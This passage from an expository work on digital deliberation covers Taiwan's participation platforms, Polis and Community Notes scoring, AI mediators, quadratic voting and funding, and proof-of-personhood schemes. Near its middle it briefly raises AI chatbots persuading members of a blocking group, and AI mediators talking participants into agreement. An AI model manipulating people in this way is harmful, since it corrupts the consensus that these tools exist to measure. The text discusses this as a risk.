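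Much of the public's contact with this system is through Join, the government's own participation site. Join is about as old as vTaiwan, although Small and colleagues call it vTaiwan's successor. Its discussion service opened on 10 February 2015, according to its official data page, *Public Policy Online Participation Platform* (2017). Any citizen can start a petition on Join, and the responsible agency must reply formally if 5,000 people sign. Bertelsmann Stiftung describes a petition about menstrual cups.

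vTaiwan's volunteers tried to get opposing parties to work out a settlement, which took months and covered few topics. Join lets many more people raise almost any subject, then leaves the decision to officials. It probably lasted because it works like ordinary administration, with a better way for the public to reach officials.

Tang believes participation has become part of each ministry's culture. As an example of the complaints that remain, she cites one that the communications regulator took three days rather than one to answer a petition about Bluetooth inspection fees. Prompt replies are useful, but how often petitions change policy would be a better test.

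### The 2024 assembly

In its last months under Tang, the ministry addressed the self-selection objection more directly. It texted a survey about AI and false information to 200,000 phone numbers. From those willing to take part, it drew a random sample of at least 400, balanced by home district, gender and occupation, according to a briefing on the website of PDIS, Tang's former office. On 23 March 2024, 447 people met in small video groups on a platform belonging to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* project. The software managed the discussion, and participants answered the same questions before and after it.

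Tang slightly overstates the group's representativeness in calling it statistically the same as the wider polity. Everyone in it had answered an unexpected text message and given up an afternoon. According to Participedia, 12 of the 44 groups also consisted of digital practitioners, who make up far less than a quarter of the population. It was still a much better sample than the Uber poll's. In total, 436 people stayed to the end and completed both surveys.

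The participants wanted firm rules for platforms. According to the ministry's results, as quoted in *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, 85.3 per cent thought large platforms should bear the main responsibility for the integrity of information, and 85.5 per cent supported heavy fines for platforms that damage it through the misuse of AI. Most participants already held these views before the afternoon's discussion, when the figures were 3.2 and 4.4 points higher. An opinion poll of the same people would therefore have given the ministry much the same answer, although support that remains after a discussion is worth more than a first reaction.

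The Ministry of Digital Affairs said it would treat the assembly's views as "important references" for policy, so they were advisory. In July the legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which requires large platforms to verify who is behind an advertisement and can make them liable for victims' losses if they leave fraudulent ads up.

Tang now describes the assembly as a response to scammers' deepfake advertisements and an alternative to top-down censorship. Its official subject was wider, and fraud was already a government priority. *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024), a review of Taiwan's defences against foreign information manipulation, dates the turn towards fighting fraud to 2022. The assembly showed legislators that voters would back strict duties for platforms, but it is much harder to show that legislators would have passed a weaker law without it.

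### Taiwan as a model in 2025 and 2026

vTaiwan survives on a smaller scale. People Powered, an organisation that promotes participatory democracy, describes it in a case study that *vTaiwanは2025年現在は政府支援を受けていない* (2025) quotes. Volunteers run it without direct government support, as a laboratory for trying out methods. g0v was still holding its hackathons in 2025. Join continues as a government service, and its Polis data page carried an update from June 2026.

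Tang left office in May 2024 and has since promoted Taiwan's experience abroad. In Madrid in May 2026, she argued that elections collect the public's views only in short bursts every few years, which is too seldom for complicated, fast-moving questions. GovInsider's *Taiwan's first digital minister on building a trustworthy public system* presents Taiwan's response to the 2014 crisis as a prototype for something better.

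Austria's national climate assembly used Polis in 2022 to consult more than 5,000 people, but the conditions around the software in Taiwan are harder to reproduce. Freedom House's *Taiwan* report describes one of Asia's freest online environments, with affordable access and an active civil society that works with government and industry against Chinese disinformation. A common threat gives those groups a reason to cooperate that most countries lack. It can hardly be the whole explanation, since fear of China also set the students against their government in 2014. The supply of skilled volunteers may matter more. g0v had spent two years building tools before any minister asked for its help, and a government that adopts the software without such a community will have nobody outside its own offices to run a consultation that both sides trust.

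On 10 August 2026 the transport committee of Taiwan's legislature held a public hearing on a bill to regulate ride-hailing, the subject that had made vTaiwan famous.

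## Algorithms that look for agreement across groups

The organisers of Taiwan's Uber consultation used Polis to find statements that people on both sides could accept. Researchers call this bridging, which means ranking statements by their support across opposed groups rather than their total support. Ovadya and Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023) uses a stricter definition, in which a system is bridging to the extent that it increases understanding and trust across divides. Software cannot observe trust directly, so in practice it counts votes or ratings.

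### How Polis works

The convener of a Polis conversation starts it with a set of short statements. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 conversations and found that the median convener wrote 23 opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but cannot reply to anyone else's, so they have little opportunity to argue.

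The answers form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Much of it is usually empty, because few people vote on everything in a large conversation. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes what the software does next:

1. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
2. It treats each person's row as a point in a space with one dimension per statement, and flattens that space into a two-dimensional map. The method, principal component analysis, finds the flat surface that lies closest to all the points, so people who vote alike usually land near one another.
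3. It divides the map into groups with k-means clustering, which places a few centres and assigns each person to the nearest one, so as to keep the distances small.

Grossi objects to the first step on democratic grounds, because it attributes opinions to people who never expressed them.

Polis sorts participants into two to five groups and then scores each statement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains the scoring. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member will agree as (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2), then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 keep a single early vote from counting as unanimous support, since one agree vote gives 2/3 instead of 1.

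Suppose group A has 900 people, group B has 100, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in A | Agree in B | Total support | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 855 | 10 | 86.5% | 856/902 × 11/102 ≈ 0.10 |
| Statement Y | 630 | 70 | 70% | 631/902 × 71/102 ≈ 0.49 |

Polis ranks statement Y first, whereas a majority vote would rank statement X first. The Computational Democracy Project intended this difference, so that even a small group united against a statement can keep it from scoring high.

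The score also depends on how the software divides people into groups. If other statements divided the same 1,000 people into two groups of 500, with 50 members of B in each, X would win 86.5 per cent in both groups and score about 0.75. Y would still score about 0.49, so X would be ahead even though nobody had changed their vote on either statement.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, found a similar problem when they applied the Polis score to real approval votes collected during the 2007 French presidential election. The centrist François Bayrou had 47 per cent approval, from voters across the spectrum, but ranked 11th of 12 candidates on the Polis score. Blair and colleagues suggest looking at pairs of supporters instead. A statement would do well if many people support it and those people disagree with one another about a lot else, so the software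 would not have to choose a single way of dividing people into groups.

Their method also copes better with missing votes. In the Polis datasets they checked, the typical conversation had about 15 per cent of the possible votes. When they hid most of the French votes, imitating how Polis chooses which statements to show, the Polis ranking tended to run opposite to the ranking from the complete data. The French votes were on twelve or sixteen presidential candidates, which is quite different from voting on a hundred statements about taxis, but a convener who is missing most of the votes has reason to be careful with the top-ranked statements.

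The number of groups is also uncertain. Gelauff regrouped the final votes of 112 conversations and got the same number of groups as Polis in only 70, though he does not claim that his numbers are better. Polis builds each grouping on the previous one, so its result depends partly on the order in which votes arrive. It also searches only for groupings of two or more, and it reported exactly two groups in about three-quarters of conversations. A Polis report of two groups is therefore weak evidence that a public was divided in two.

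### Community Notes

Community Notes applies bridging to posts on X, where there is no convener and no fixed question. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) gives the equation that the software fits to the ratings:

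predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous rater *u* is, and *i*ₙ is the general helpfulness of note *n*. The last term accounts for partisanship. The software uses past ratings to infer each rater's position *f*ᵤ on a scale, and *f*ₙ measures how strongly the note appeals to raters at one end of it. X publishes a note if its general helpfulness is high enough (the standard cut-off has been 0.4), and in practice the note needs about ten ratings first.

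In a simplified example, μ + *i*ᵤ is 0.3 for everyone and each rater's position is either −1 or +1. Raters at −1 give note P an average of 0.9, and raters at +1 give it 0.1. The equation fits if P has a general helpfulness of 0.2 and a slant of −0.4. Both groups give note Q an average of 0.75, so its helpfulness is 0.45 and its slant is zero. If nine in ten of P's raters are at −1, P's overall average is 0.82, which is higher than Q's, but X publishes only Q.

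This avoids Polis's trouble with group boundaries because it places raters along a line instead of in groups. But X's version has only one line, so it cannot properly represent people who side with one camp on the economy and the other on religion.

Published notes reduce the spread of misleading posts. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme, cite one study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared, and another in which the average reduction in spread was 62 per cent. In a third study, 97 per cent of a sample of notes about Covid vaccines were judged entirely accurate.

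However, the notes come late. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median delay of 18.1 hours, whereas posts have an average repost half-life of 6.25 hours. If reposts kept falling at that rate, about 87 per cent of them would come before the note. A note that cut the remaining reposts by 46 per cent would then prevent only about 6 per cent of the total. This estimate is rough, since some posts spread for days, but it shows how a note can substantially reduce reposts after it appears and still have little effect on the total. There is also little sign that notes change what corrected users post later, as *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports.

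Most notes never appear. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health and found that 87.9 per cent never collected enough votes for a verdict. Published notes can also disappear as more ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2 per cent of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on politics and health were more likely to do so. Corrections that both sides accept could be particularly useful to readers on those subjects.

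### When AI writes the notes

In September 2025 X began letting AI programs propose notes, with human raters still deciding which ones to show. By June 2026 X's own AI writer produced 41 per cent of proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown, according to Miller and colleagues. Its notes received only 22 per cent of the ratings, partly because it withdraws notes that get poor early ratings. The daily number of notes rated helpful, whether written by people or AI, rose by 86 per cent in the first year.

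The evidence on the quality of AI-written notes is mixed but fairly positive. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X. Raters approved 13 per cent of its notes, compared with 18 per cent of human notes, but marked only 1.1 per cent as unhelpful, compared with 4.1 per cent for humans. The comparison disadvantages the AI because its notes tended to arrive later and receive fewer ratings, which the scoring penalises.

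Ratings are now scarce. Arora and colleagues found that volunteers and AI submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35 per cent. They propose reusing approved notes. Of 340 claims that had received a helpful note on X, 140 also appeared on Bluesky. About 73 per cent of the matches their software made were correct. Attaching the wrong correction to about one in four matched posts would annoy people, so the software needs to improve before anyone runs it unsupervised.

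Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator, which covers online deception, objects that power over the notes has passed to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". X now runs the largest automated writer. Thousands of volunteers can still reject the notes it proposes, which matters more than who drafts them, but they can only choose among notes that have been written. X also trained its writer on what past raters liked. That should produce notes that both sides accept, but it may also lead to fewer corrections that one side needs and would rather not see.

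### The Habermas Machine

Polis and Community Notes select from existing texts. Language models can write new ones, or sort free text from thousands of people, as Talk to the City does in Japan. The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses language models as a mediator. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024.

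Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts several statements for the whole group. A second model predicts how each member would rate the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to choose the leading draft. The members then criticise that draft, and the system revises it. The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026).

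*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator. The margin is modest, and the mediators were lay participants, not professionals. Group members' views moved closer together after the mediated discussion, but not when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. Views shifted towards the majority, although the revised statements took account of what dissenters had written.

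It is less clear what the convergence means. Tessler and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it, and see it as a starting point for negotiation or a decision. The philosopher Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never asked people to steer their discussions towards agreement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) adds the practical limit that the machine does not inform participants, so someone else has to make sure they know the subject.

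*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics don't take part, the AI will find common ground only among everyone else, and the result will overstate how much the public agrees.

*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI has sped up the mediator's work but not that of the participants, who still have to read, write and come back. Its remedy is to give each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. This would answer Lippmann's complaint that citizens lack time, but only by taking them out of the discussion, and Dewey is unlikely to have seen that as an improvement.

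### Prosocial media

*Prosocial Media* (2025), by Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues including Tang and Siddarth, proposes building bridging into the social media feed itself. The platform would identify communities from declared membership and shared attitudes, and label each post with the communities for which it is bridging or balancing. A bridging post appeals across a community's internal divisions, and a balancing post gives the different sides a fair hearing. A nurse might see that a post about hospital closures had support from both staff and managers at her hospital, and that another was popular only with her union.

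This is closer to Simmel's intersecting circles than Community Notes is, because it replaces X's single scale with many communities that each have their own disagreements. Communities and individuals could pay to give more weight to the content they value, and the platform would subsidise those it serves badly until they could pay too. Without the subsidies, rich communities would fill everyone's feed. But, as with votes weighted by group, somebody would have to decide which communities are real. The labels also need care, because readers can infer something about whoever shared a post marked as popular among gay Catholics.

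### Objections to bridging

Critics complain that agreement can be bland, like the Uber poll's support for safety. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that the most widely approved statements may be less relevant, and that a useful consensus should cover the issues that matter to people. Polis made this worse by how it chose which statements to show. Gelauff works out that its formula favours statements that have drawn agreement and squares the result. After ten votes, a statement with ten agrees has 121 times the priority of an otherwise identical one with ten disagrees.

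One reply is to give platitudes less weight, as Blair and colleagues suggest, though a moderator or a language model would then have to decide which statements are platitudes. A more modest reply is to use bridging only to identify what people already agree on, so that debate can focus on the rest. In Taiwan, once officials knew that both sides wanted Uber to carry insurance, they had fewer disagreements left to resolve.

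A second worry is that the minority may be right. Multiplication protects group B from a statement it hates, but it also protects a group that wants to keep an unfair privilege. It does nothing for people whose views are unpopular in every group, such as the early campaigners for many reforms. On Community Notes, a true correction stays hidden if one side refuses to call it helpful. A majority vote wouldn't help these campaigners either, but it would let a large majority overrule a small group of landlords or slave owners.

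Conveners can reduce this problem by publishing more than the top-ranked statements. Polis also shows which statements set each group apart. Grossi describes methods that choose a whole list of statements in proportion to support. If the list has ten places, 100 people out of 1,000 who agree on a statement can claim a place for it, however much the other 900 dislike it. For questions of fact, agreement is only a rough guide to truth, and the sources a note cites deserve more attention than its score.

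Fake participants are a more serious threat to bridging than to an ordinary poll, because bridging gives even a small group a veto, and relatively few fake members can change how that group votes. Polis normally recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who deletes it can return as a new person. In the example of groups A and B, a supporter of X could create 50 fake participants who agree with X, disagree with Y, and otherwise vote like members of B, which places them in B. X's score would rise from 0.10 to about 0.38 and Y's would fall from 0.49 to about 0.33, putting X in first place. In a plain count, the same 50 votes would raise support for X by less than one percentage point.

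Organisers can ask for proof that each participant is one real person, or invite a random sample, as Taiwan's digital ministry did in 2024. Community Notes required its first contributors to have a verified phone number (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, *Birdwatch*, 2022). Such checks keep out many fake accounts but not hostile people. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes research in which even a small fraction of low-quality raters could keep helpful notes from being published.

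Campaigners could also use AI to win the same votes honestly, or nearly so, by persuading real people. Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A campaigner who knew which small group was blocking a statement could send chatbots to talk to its members. Persuading 50 real people would move the score even more than adding 50 fake ones, and identity checks would not prevent it.

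The mediator could also persuade participants. If their views converge after they read a machine's statement, their ratings alone cannot show whether the machine found their common ground or talked them into agreeing. Asking them again some weeks later and comparing mediators built by different organisations would help to distinguish the two. Grossi also recommends caution with language models because nobody can in practice repeat and check the calculation that produced their output. For important decisions, he would often prefer a simpler algorithm, even if it did the job less well. Polis has faults, but it does not argue with anyone. Its participants may still have spent the previous week talking to a chatbot that does, and no counting rule can correct for its influence.

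## RadicalxChange and web3: quadratic rules and decentralised identity

Someone who invents participants in a Polis conversation can change which statements rank highest. Under the rules that first made Glen Weyl known outside economics, inventing participants can also earn money. Weyl and Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *Radical Markets* (2018) that societies used markets too little and designed them badly. They proposed a tax like Sun Yat-sen's on all kinds of property, under which owners would set their own price and have to sell at it. They also proposed letting voters get extra votes on the questions they cared about most, at a steeply rising price.

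RadicalxChange, which Weyl founded to develop these ideas, held its first conference in Detroit in March 2019. Buterin and Tang both joined its board. Buterin brought the ideas to web3, its builders' name for online services that run on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. He explains in his essay on *Plurality* why they appealed there. Crypto grew out of a movement that wanted independence from governments and corporations, but Ethereum's survival depends on mathematical research, open-source software and other goods that anyone can use for free. Its community had to fund them without tax revenue. It also had newly rich donors, and programmers used to turning economic rules into code.

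### Paying for extra votes

Under quadratic voting, *n* votes on one question cost *n*² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. The *n*th vote alone costs *n*² − (*n* − 1)² = 2*n* − 1, so the fifth costs 9 credits and the tenth costs 19.

A sensible voter buys votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to her. Suppose each vote has the same small chance *p* of changing the result, and winning is worth *v* credits. Each vote is then worth *pv* credits, and the *n*th vote costs about 2*n*, so she stops near *n* = *pv*/2. A neighbour who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes. A flat price would not have this effect, because a voter who found the first vote worth buying would find the hundredth worth buying too.

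Suppose 60 residents would each pay $10 to keep a road open to traffic, and 40 would each pay $30 to close it. In an ordinary vote, the road stays open by 60 to 40. Under quadratic voting, each of the 40 buys three times as many votes as each of the 60, so they win by two to one. Closing the road is also worth twice as much to the residents overall, $1,200 against $600 for keeping it open.

Weyl first proposed that people pay for votes with money. He and Steven Lalley proved that in a large population the result comes close to the best decision overall. They assumed that each voter acts alone, votes under only one identity and thinks a vote has the same influence whoever casts it. They also assumed that everyone values a dollar equally, which is plainly false. A millionaire could buy far more votes than her cleaner even if both cared equally about the outcome.

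Organisers therefore usually give everyone the same number of free credits. This removes the advantage of wealth, but the credits then show only how much a person cares about one item compared with the others. On a ten-item ballot, someone who cares intensely about every item will vote the same way as someone mildly interested in them all.

Colorado's House Democrats tried the method in April 2019, when they had more spending bills than they could fund. Each of the 41 members got 100 tokens to spend on about a hundred bills, enough for ten votes on one bill or five on each of four. An equal-pay bill came first with 60 votes, and the leadership treated the ranking as advice. Democratic legislators used the method again in later years, but in January 2024 a Denver judge ruled that their secret ballots broke the state's open meetings law. Secrecy had let members defy party leaders and lobbyists,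 but it had also hidden their priorities from voters.

Taiwan's presidential hackathon gives each voter 99 credits to divide among civic projects. As Tang often explains, ten votes for one project would cost 100 credits, so a voter can cast at most nine for a favourite, which leaves 18 credits. Four votes for a second project use 16 of those, and the last two buy one vote each for two more projects. People who came to support a friend thus have a reason to read about other projects. The winning teams receive the president's promise to put their ideas into practice, but no prize money.

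Neither case shows whether an ordinary ballot would have led to a worse choice. The evidence from surveys is a little stronger. In *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) cite two research teams who found that quadratic ballots measured people's preferences more accurately.

Voters with genuine identities can still gain by cooperating. Suppose Ann cares only about a park and Ben only about a library, and each has 100 credits. If they vote separately, each project gets 10 votes. If they both spend 50 credits on each project, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) derives this gain, a factor of √2, for a grants programme run by the blockchain project Optimism.

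### Matching many small gifts

Quadratic voting needs a fixed list of options. In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) wanted a rule that let anyone propose a project at any time. They started from the usual problem with public goods. If spending another dollar on a free program benefits each of its 100 users by 2 cents, that dollar creates $2 of value, but no user will give a dollar to gain 2 cents.

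In their answer, quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts:

funding = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)²

A sponsor pays the difference between this amount and what the donors gave.

| Gifts | Donors pay | Project receives | Sponsor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One donor of $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Four donors of $25 | $100 | $400 | $300 |
| One hundred donors of $1 | $100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
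| One donor of $100 who poses as 100 donors of $1 | $100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

To prove that this is the right amount, let *S* be the sum of the square roots, so the funding is *S*². When a donor who has given *c* adds a little more, the funding rises by *S*/√*c* times as much. With 100 donors of $1, *S*/√*c* is 100, so an extra cent from any of them brings the project an extra dollar. Each donor stops giving when an extra dollar for the project is worth √*c*/*S* dollars to her, which here is one cent. Across all the donors, these values add up to *S*/*S*, or one dollar, so the last dollar spent is worth a dollar to them together. Economists regard this as the point where spending should stop.

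Governments already match small gifts in cruder ways. New York City paid six dollars for each dollar given to a local election campaign, up to $175 per gift. Buterin and colleagues offered their formula as a principled replacement for such arbitrary ratios, and they discussed campaign finance more fully than any other use.

Their proof assumes a sponsor who can pay whatever the formula requires, donors who neither coordinate nor care about one another, and a society that has already distributed wealth fairly by some other means. The last assumption matters because a rich person with a popular cause can otherwise direct a great deal of other people's money. If one donor of $10,000 joins the hundred donors of $1, *S* doubles to 200, the project receives $40,000, and the sponsor's share rises from $9,900 to $29,900.

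Finally, the sponsor must know who everyone is. The last row of the table describes a Sybil attack, in which one person gains influence by posing as many. A donor who also owns the project turns $100 into $10,000 this way. Buterin and colleagues warn that the scheme could not get started without fraud control.

A sponsor with a limited budget can reduce the damage by paying only part of the subsidy. In one version, the project gets a tenth of the quadratic amount plus nine tenths of the plain sum of contributions. In the paper's example, a cheat poses as 20 people, pays $20 in total and gets $40 back. This omits the share of the plain sum, which adds another $18. The paper also gives ten fake people as the minimum for a profitable fraud, but under the full formula two are enough, since they would get back $2.20 for $2.

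Conspiracies among real people are harder to keep together. Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into a sham project and share the proceeds. A member who secretly keeps her $1,000 loses only about $200 of her share, so she gains by cheating the others. This protection fails when the members can watch or punish one another, or simply like one another. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge a paradox here, because they want to help communities form but rely on donors not already having strong ties.

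### Gitcoin and donors who act alike

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, adopted the formula soon after the paper appeared. Foundations and companies supply a fixed pot for each round, usually between $50,000 and $200,000 according to Miller, Weyl and Kanich. Gitcoin calculates the full subsidy for every project, then scales them all to fit the pot, so a larger share for one project leaves less for the rest.

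Suppose the pot is $10,000, project A has 100 donors of $1 and project B has ten donors of $10. Their full subsidies would be $9,900 and $900, so A would get about $9,170 of the pot and B about $830. If 207 wallets (blockchain accounts) then gave $1 each to project C, C would get almost $8,000, leaving about $1,850 for A and $170 for B. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* describes a real round in which 207 wallets, all created at around the same time, gave similar amounts to a project called Crypto Babes Club and nothing to any other.

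Enthusiasm from honest donors can distort the results too. Six of the eight volunteer round managers whom Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed complained that the formula favoured popular projects, and several used the phrase "popularity contest". One said donors had no time to read every description, so success depended on how many people could remember a project's name. Projects could raise more by advertising than by improving their work.

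In an earlier post on an Ethereum research forum, *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Buterin pointed out that two people are enough to break the scheme. Each gives a large sum to a sham project that hands the money back to them. If each gives $10,000, the full subsidy is $20,000, and if they give enough they can take nearly all of a fixed pot.

The subsidy is a sum over pairs of donors, and each pair adds 2√(*c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ). His remedy multiplies that amount by *M*/(*M* + *T*), where *T* measures how much the pair give to the same projects and *M* is a figure the organiser chooses. With *M* at $100, the two conspirators get $198 instead of $20,000, and they can never reach $200 however much they give.

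A reader objected that environmentalists who support the same green projects would look like a conspiracy. Buterin agreed that the rule worked against strong preferences that people sincerely share. He thought this was often good, because close groups already have ways to cooperate and need less help. In his later essay he was less satisfied with the rule, because the amount an attacker can take still grows with the square of the number of accounts. He called the search for a better rule an open research problem.

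Weyl's thinking was changing in the same direction. The mathematics behind *Radical Markets* had treated ties between people mainly as a source of error. By the time of his 2022 essay "Why I Am a Pluralist", he wanted institutions to support cooperation between different social groups. In *Plurality*, he and Tang give a statistical reason for counting groups as well as people. If 10,000 people vote by tossing coins, the two sides will typically differ by only about 100 votes, so a bloc of 100 has roughly as much influence as all the others together. They still think markets are a safer way than world government to coordinate people across great social distances.

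Miller, Weyl and Kanich then designed a funding rule around groups, based on Simmel's intersecting circles. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so the designers treated the supporters of each project as a group. A project earns a subsidy when people from different groups support it. Suppose two people each give $1 to a mapping project and $1 to something else. They bring the mapping project a subsidy if their other dollars go to different projects, such as a climate charity and a privacy tool, but not if both go to the climate charity. The 207 wallets would have brought Crypto Babes Club no subsidy, because they gave to no other project.

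Of the 38 rounds held after Gitcoin introduced the rule in late 2023, 32 used it, alone or mixed with the old one, and distributed about $4 million. All eight interviewees thought it distributed money better than the old one. This is encouraging, but they were a small sample of volunteers, and the interviewers had designed the rule. One manager noticed that donors who independently recognised the same good projects lost influence. Half of the interviewees worried that people would take less interest now that a one-dollar donation no longer attracted a huge match. Those matches had been part of the excitement, but they also made the old rule easy to exploit.

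### Who counts as one person

Any funding formula that favours many small donors must either identify them or accept some fraud. Joel_m and umarkhaneth give a short proof in *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, a post about Gitcoin's twentieth round. Suppose a formula never rewards a donor for splitting a gift among several wallets. The software can't distinguish two real donors from one donor with two wallets, so two donors can't attract more money than one person who gave their combined total. Merging donors two at a time in this way reduces any crowd to a single large donor. A single donor gets no subsidy, so the crowd gets none either.

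Gitcoin did some of each. Joel_m and umarkhaneth simulated attacks on a round with just over 4,000 donors by splitting the gifts of each project's ten largest donors among as many as 1,000 new wallets. Under the group-based rule, no project gained more than 0.2 percentage points of funding, though they acknowledge that cleverer attacks might do better. Gitcoin's identity service, Passport, at first asked donors to connect accounts they held elsewhere, which many found tedious. Later it scored each wallet from 0 to 100 by comparing its past transactions with those of known people and known fakes. One organiser complained that the newcomers he was recruiting had no past transactions, so their gifts would apparently receive no matching funds.

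*Decentralized Society* (Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin, 2022) proposed using digital tokens as a richer kind of evidence. A university would issue one for a degree, an employer for a job, and a club for membership. Nobody could sell or transfer these tokens, so the paper calls them "soulbound", after items in the game *World of Warcraft* that players cannot trade, and it calls the account that holds them a "Soul". A fake person would find it hard to collect tokens from many unrelated groups, and a lender could judge a borrower by her record without asking for collateral. Funding schemes could also use the tokens to identify which donors belong to the same circles.

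The tokens would also help people recover blockchain accounts. Anyone who loses the secret key to an account usually loses everything in it. Some services let the owner name five friends, any three of whom can restore access, but friends can die, quarrel or sometimes conspire against the owner. Weyl and colleagues proposed community recovery, in which members of several of the owner's groups, such as former classmates and current coworkers, would have to confirm her identity. This would also discourage people from buying Souls, because a seller could use her communities to recover the one she had sold.

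Renting is harder to prevent. *Liquefaction* (2024) shows that the owner of a soulbound token can let others use it for a fee without transferring it.

A public record of people's memberships would also be useful to the secret police. The three authors therefore suggested keeping the data off the public ledger and using cryptographic proofs, which would let someone show, for example, that she is over 18 without revealing her birthday. Such proofs work well for facts that people want to show, but a lender also needs to see the loans that a borrower failed to repay. A system that lets her hide them would be a poor credit record. People with few ties, such as refugees or those who have left a closed sect, would start with almost no evidence that they exist.

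Circles, a project on Ethereum, avoids central lists. Anyone can open as many accounts as they like, and each account creates one coin an hour as a kind of basic income. A person accepts coins only from accounts that a chain of trust connects to her own, so a cheat who opens extra accounts creates coins that nobody will take. This works for money because each person can decide which coins to accept, but it works less well for an election, where everybody has to agree on who may vote. Buterin recognises this problem and suggests that some communities could weight each account by how much evidence supports it, instead of simply accepting or rejecting it.

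### World's iris scan

World, formerly Worldcoin, verifies people using biometrics instead of social ties. Its co-founders include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A metal sphere called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises, checks that she has not enrolled before and issues a World ID to her phone. People who agree to a scan can also receive a cryptocurrency. A refugee with no diploma and no local friends could enrol in minutes, which is an advantage over soulbound tokens.

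Weyl and Tang think biometric systems have to compromise either privacy or security. An operator that checks people's bodies every time they use a service can track them across different parts of their lives. If it scans them only once, as World does to protect their privacy, people can sell their accounts or have them stolen. A good enough fake eyeball would also threaten the whole system at once, whereas a corrupt university would affect only those who rely on its degrees.

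Regulators worried about the data have banned the scans in Spain and Hong Kong and opened investigations in Germany and Argentina (Fortune, 2025). The company replied that it stores no biometric data and that the information stays on the user's phone. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* (2026) adds Brazil, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea to the places that had banned World or taken action against it. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that whoever controls the Orbs could track people across borders.

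About 17.9 million people had signed up by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is far more than any scheme based on social ties has enrolled, but less than 2 per cent of World's original target of a billion. In June the company behind World began to lay off staff, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, citing Business Insider. Altman and his co-founder once presented World ID as a possible basis for a universal income. Biometric Update notes that the new plan does not mention that aim and concentrates on proving who is human in a world full of AI agents. World also offers software that lets an agent act on behalf of a verified person.

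In October 2026 World began selling its checks to companies that fear deepfakes on Zoom calls, and offered to put Orbs in their offices. In *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, Torpey (2026) points out that the first partners included Bain Capital and Pantera Capital. Bain's crypto arm and Pantera had both bought World's token, so their interest is weak evidence that other companies want the product.

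Even a perfect iris scan would leave quadratic funding open to bribery, because it would confirm that the donors are different people but not that they are acting independently. A cheat who owns a project could pay 100 people $10 each to donate another $1 of his money to it. He would spend $1,100 and the project would receive $10,000.

### The money runs short

*Decentralized Society* appeared in May 2022, the same week that the cryptocurrency TerraUSD collapsed and wiped out tens of billions of dollars. The paper expressed the hope that web3 would turn from "hyper-financialization" to social cooperation. But the projects that might have made that change depended on money from speculators. The wealth of Gitcoin's sponsors and the value of its own reserves rose and fell with token prices.

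By 2025 Gitcoin was spending about $3 million a year and earning about $1 million. Its interim director announced in *Focusing Gitcoin's Future* (2025) that it would close its software unit. When the unit shut at the end of May, the website that held many projects' descriptions also went offline, but Passport continued under another owner.

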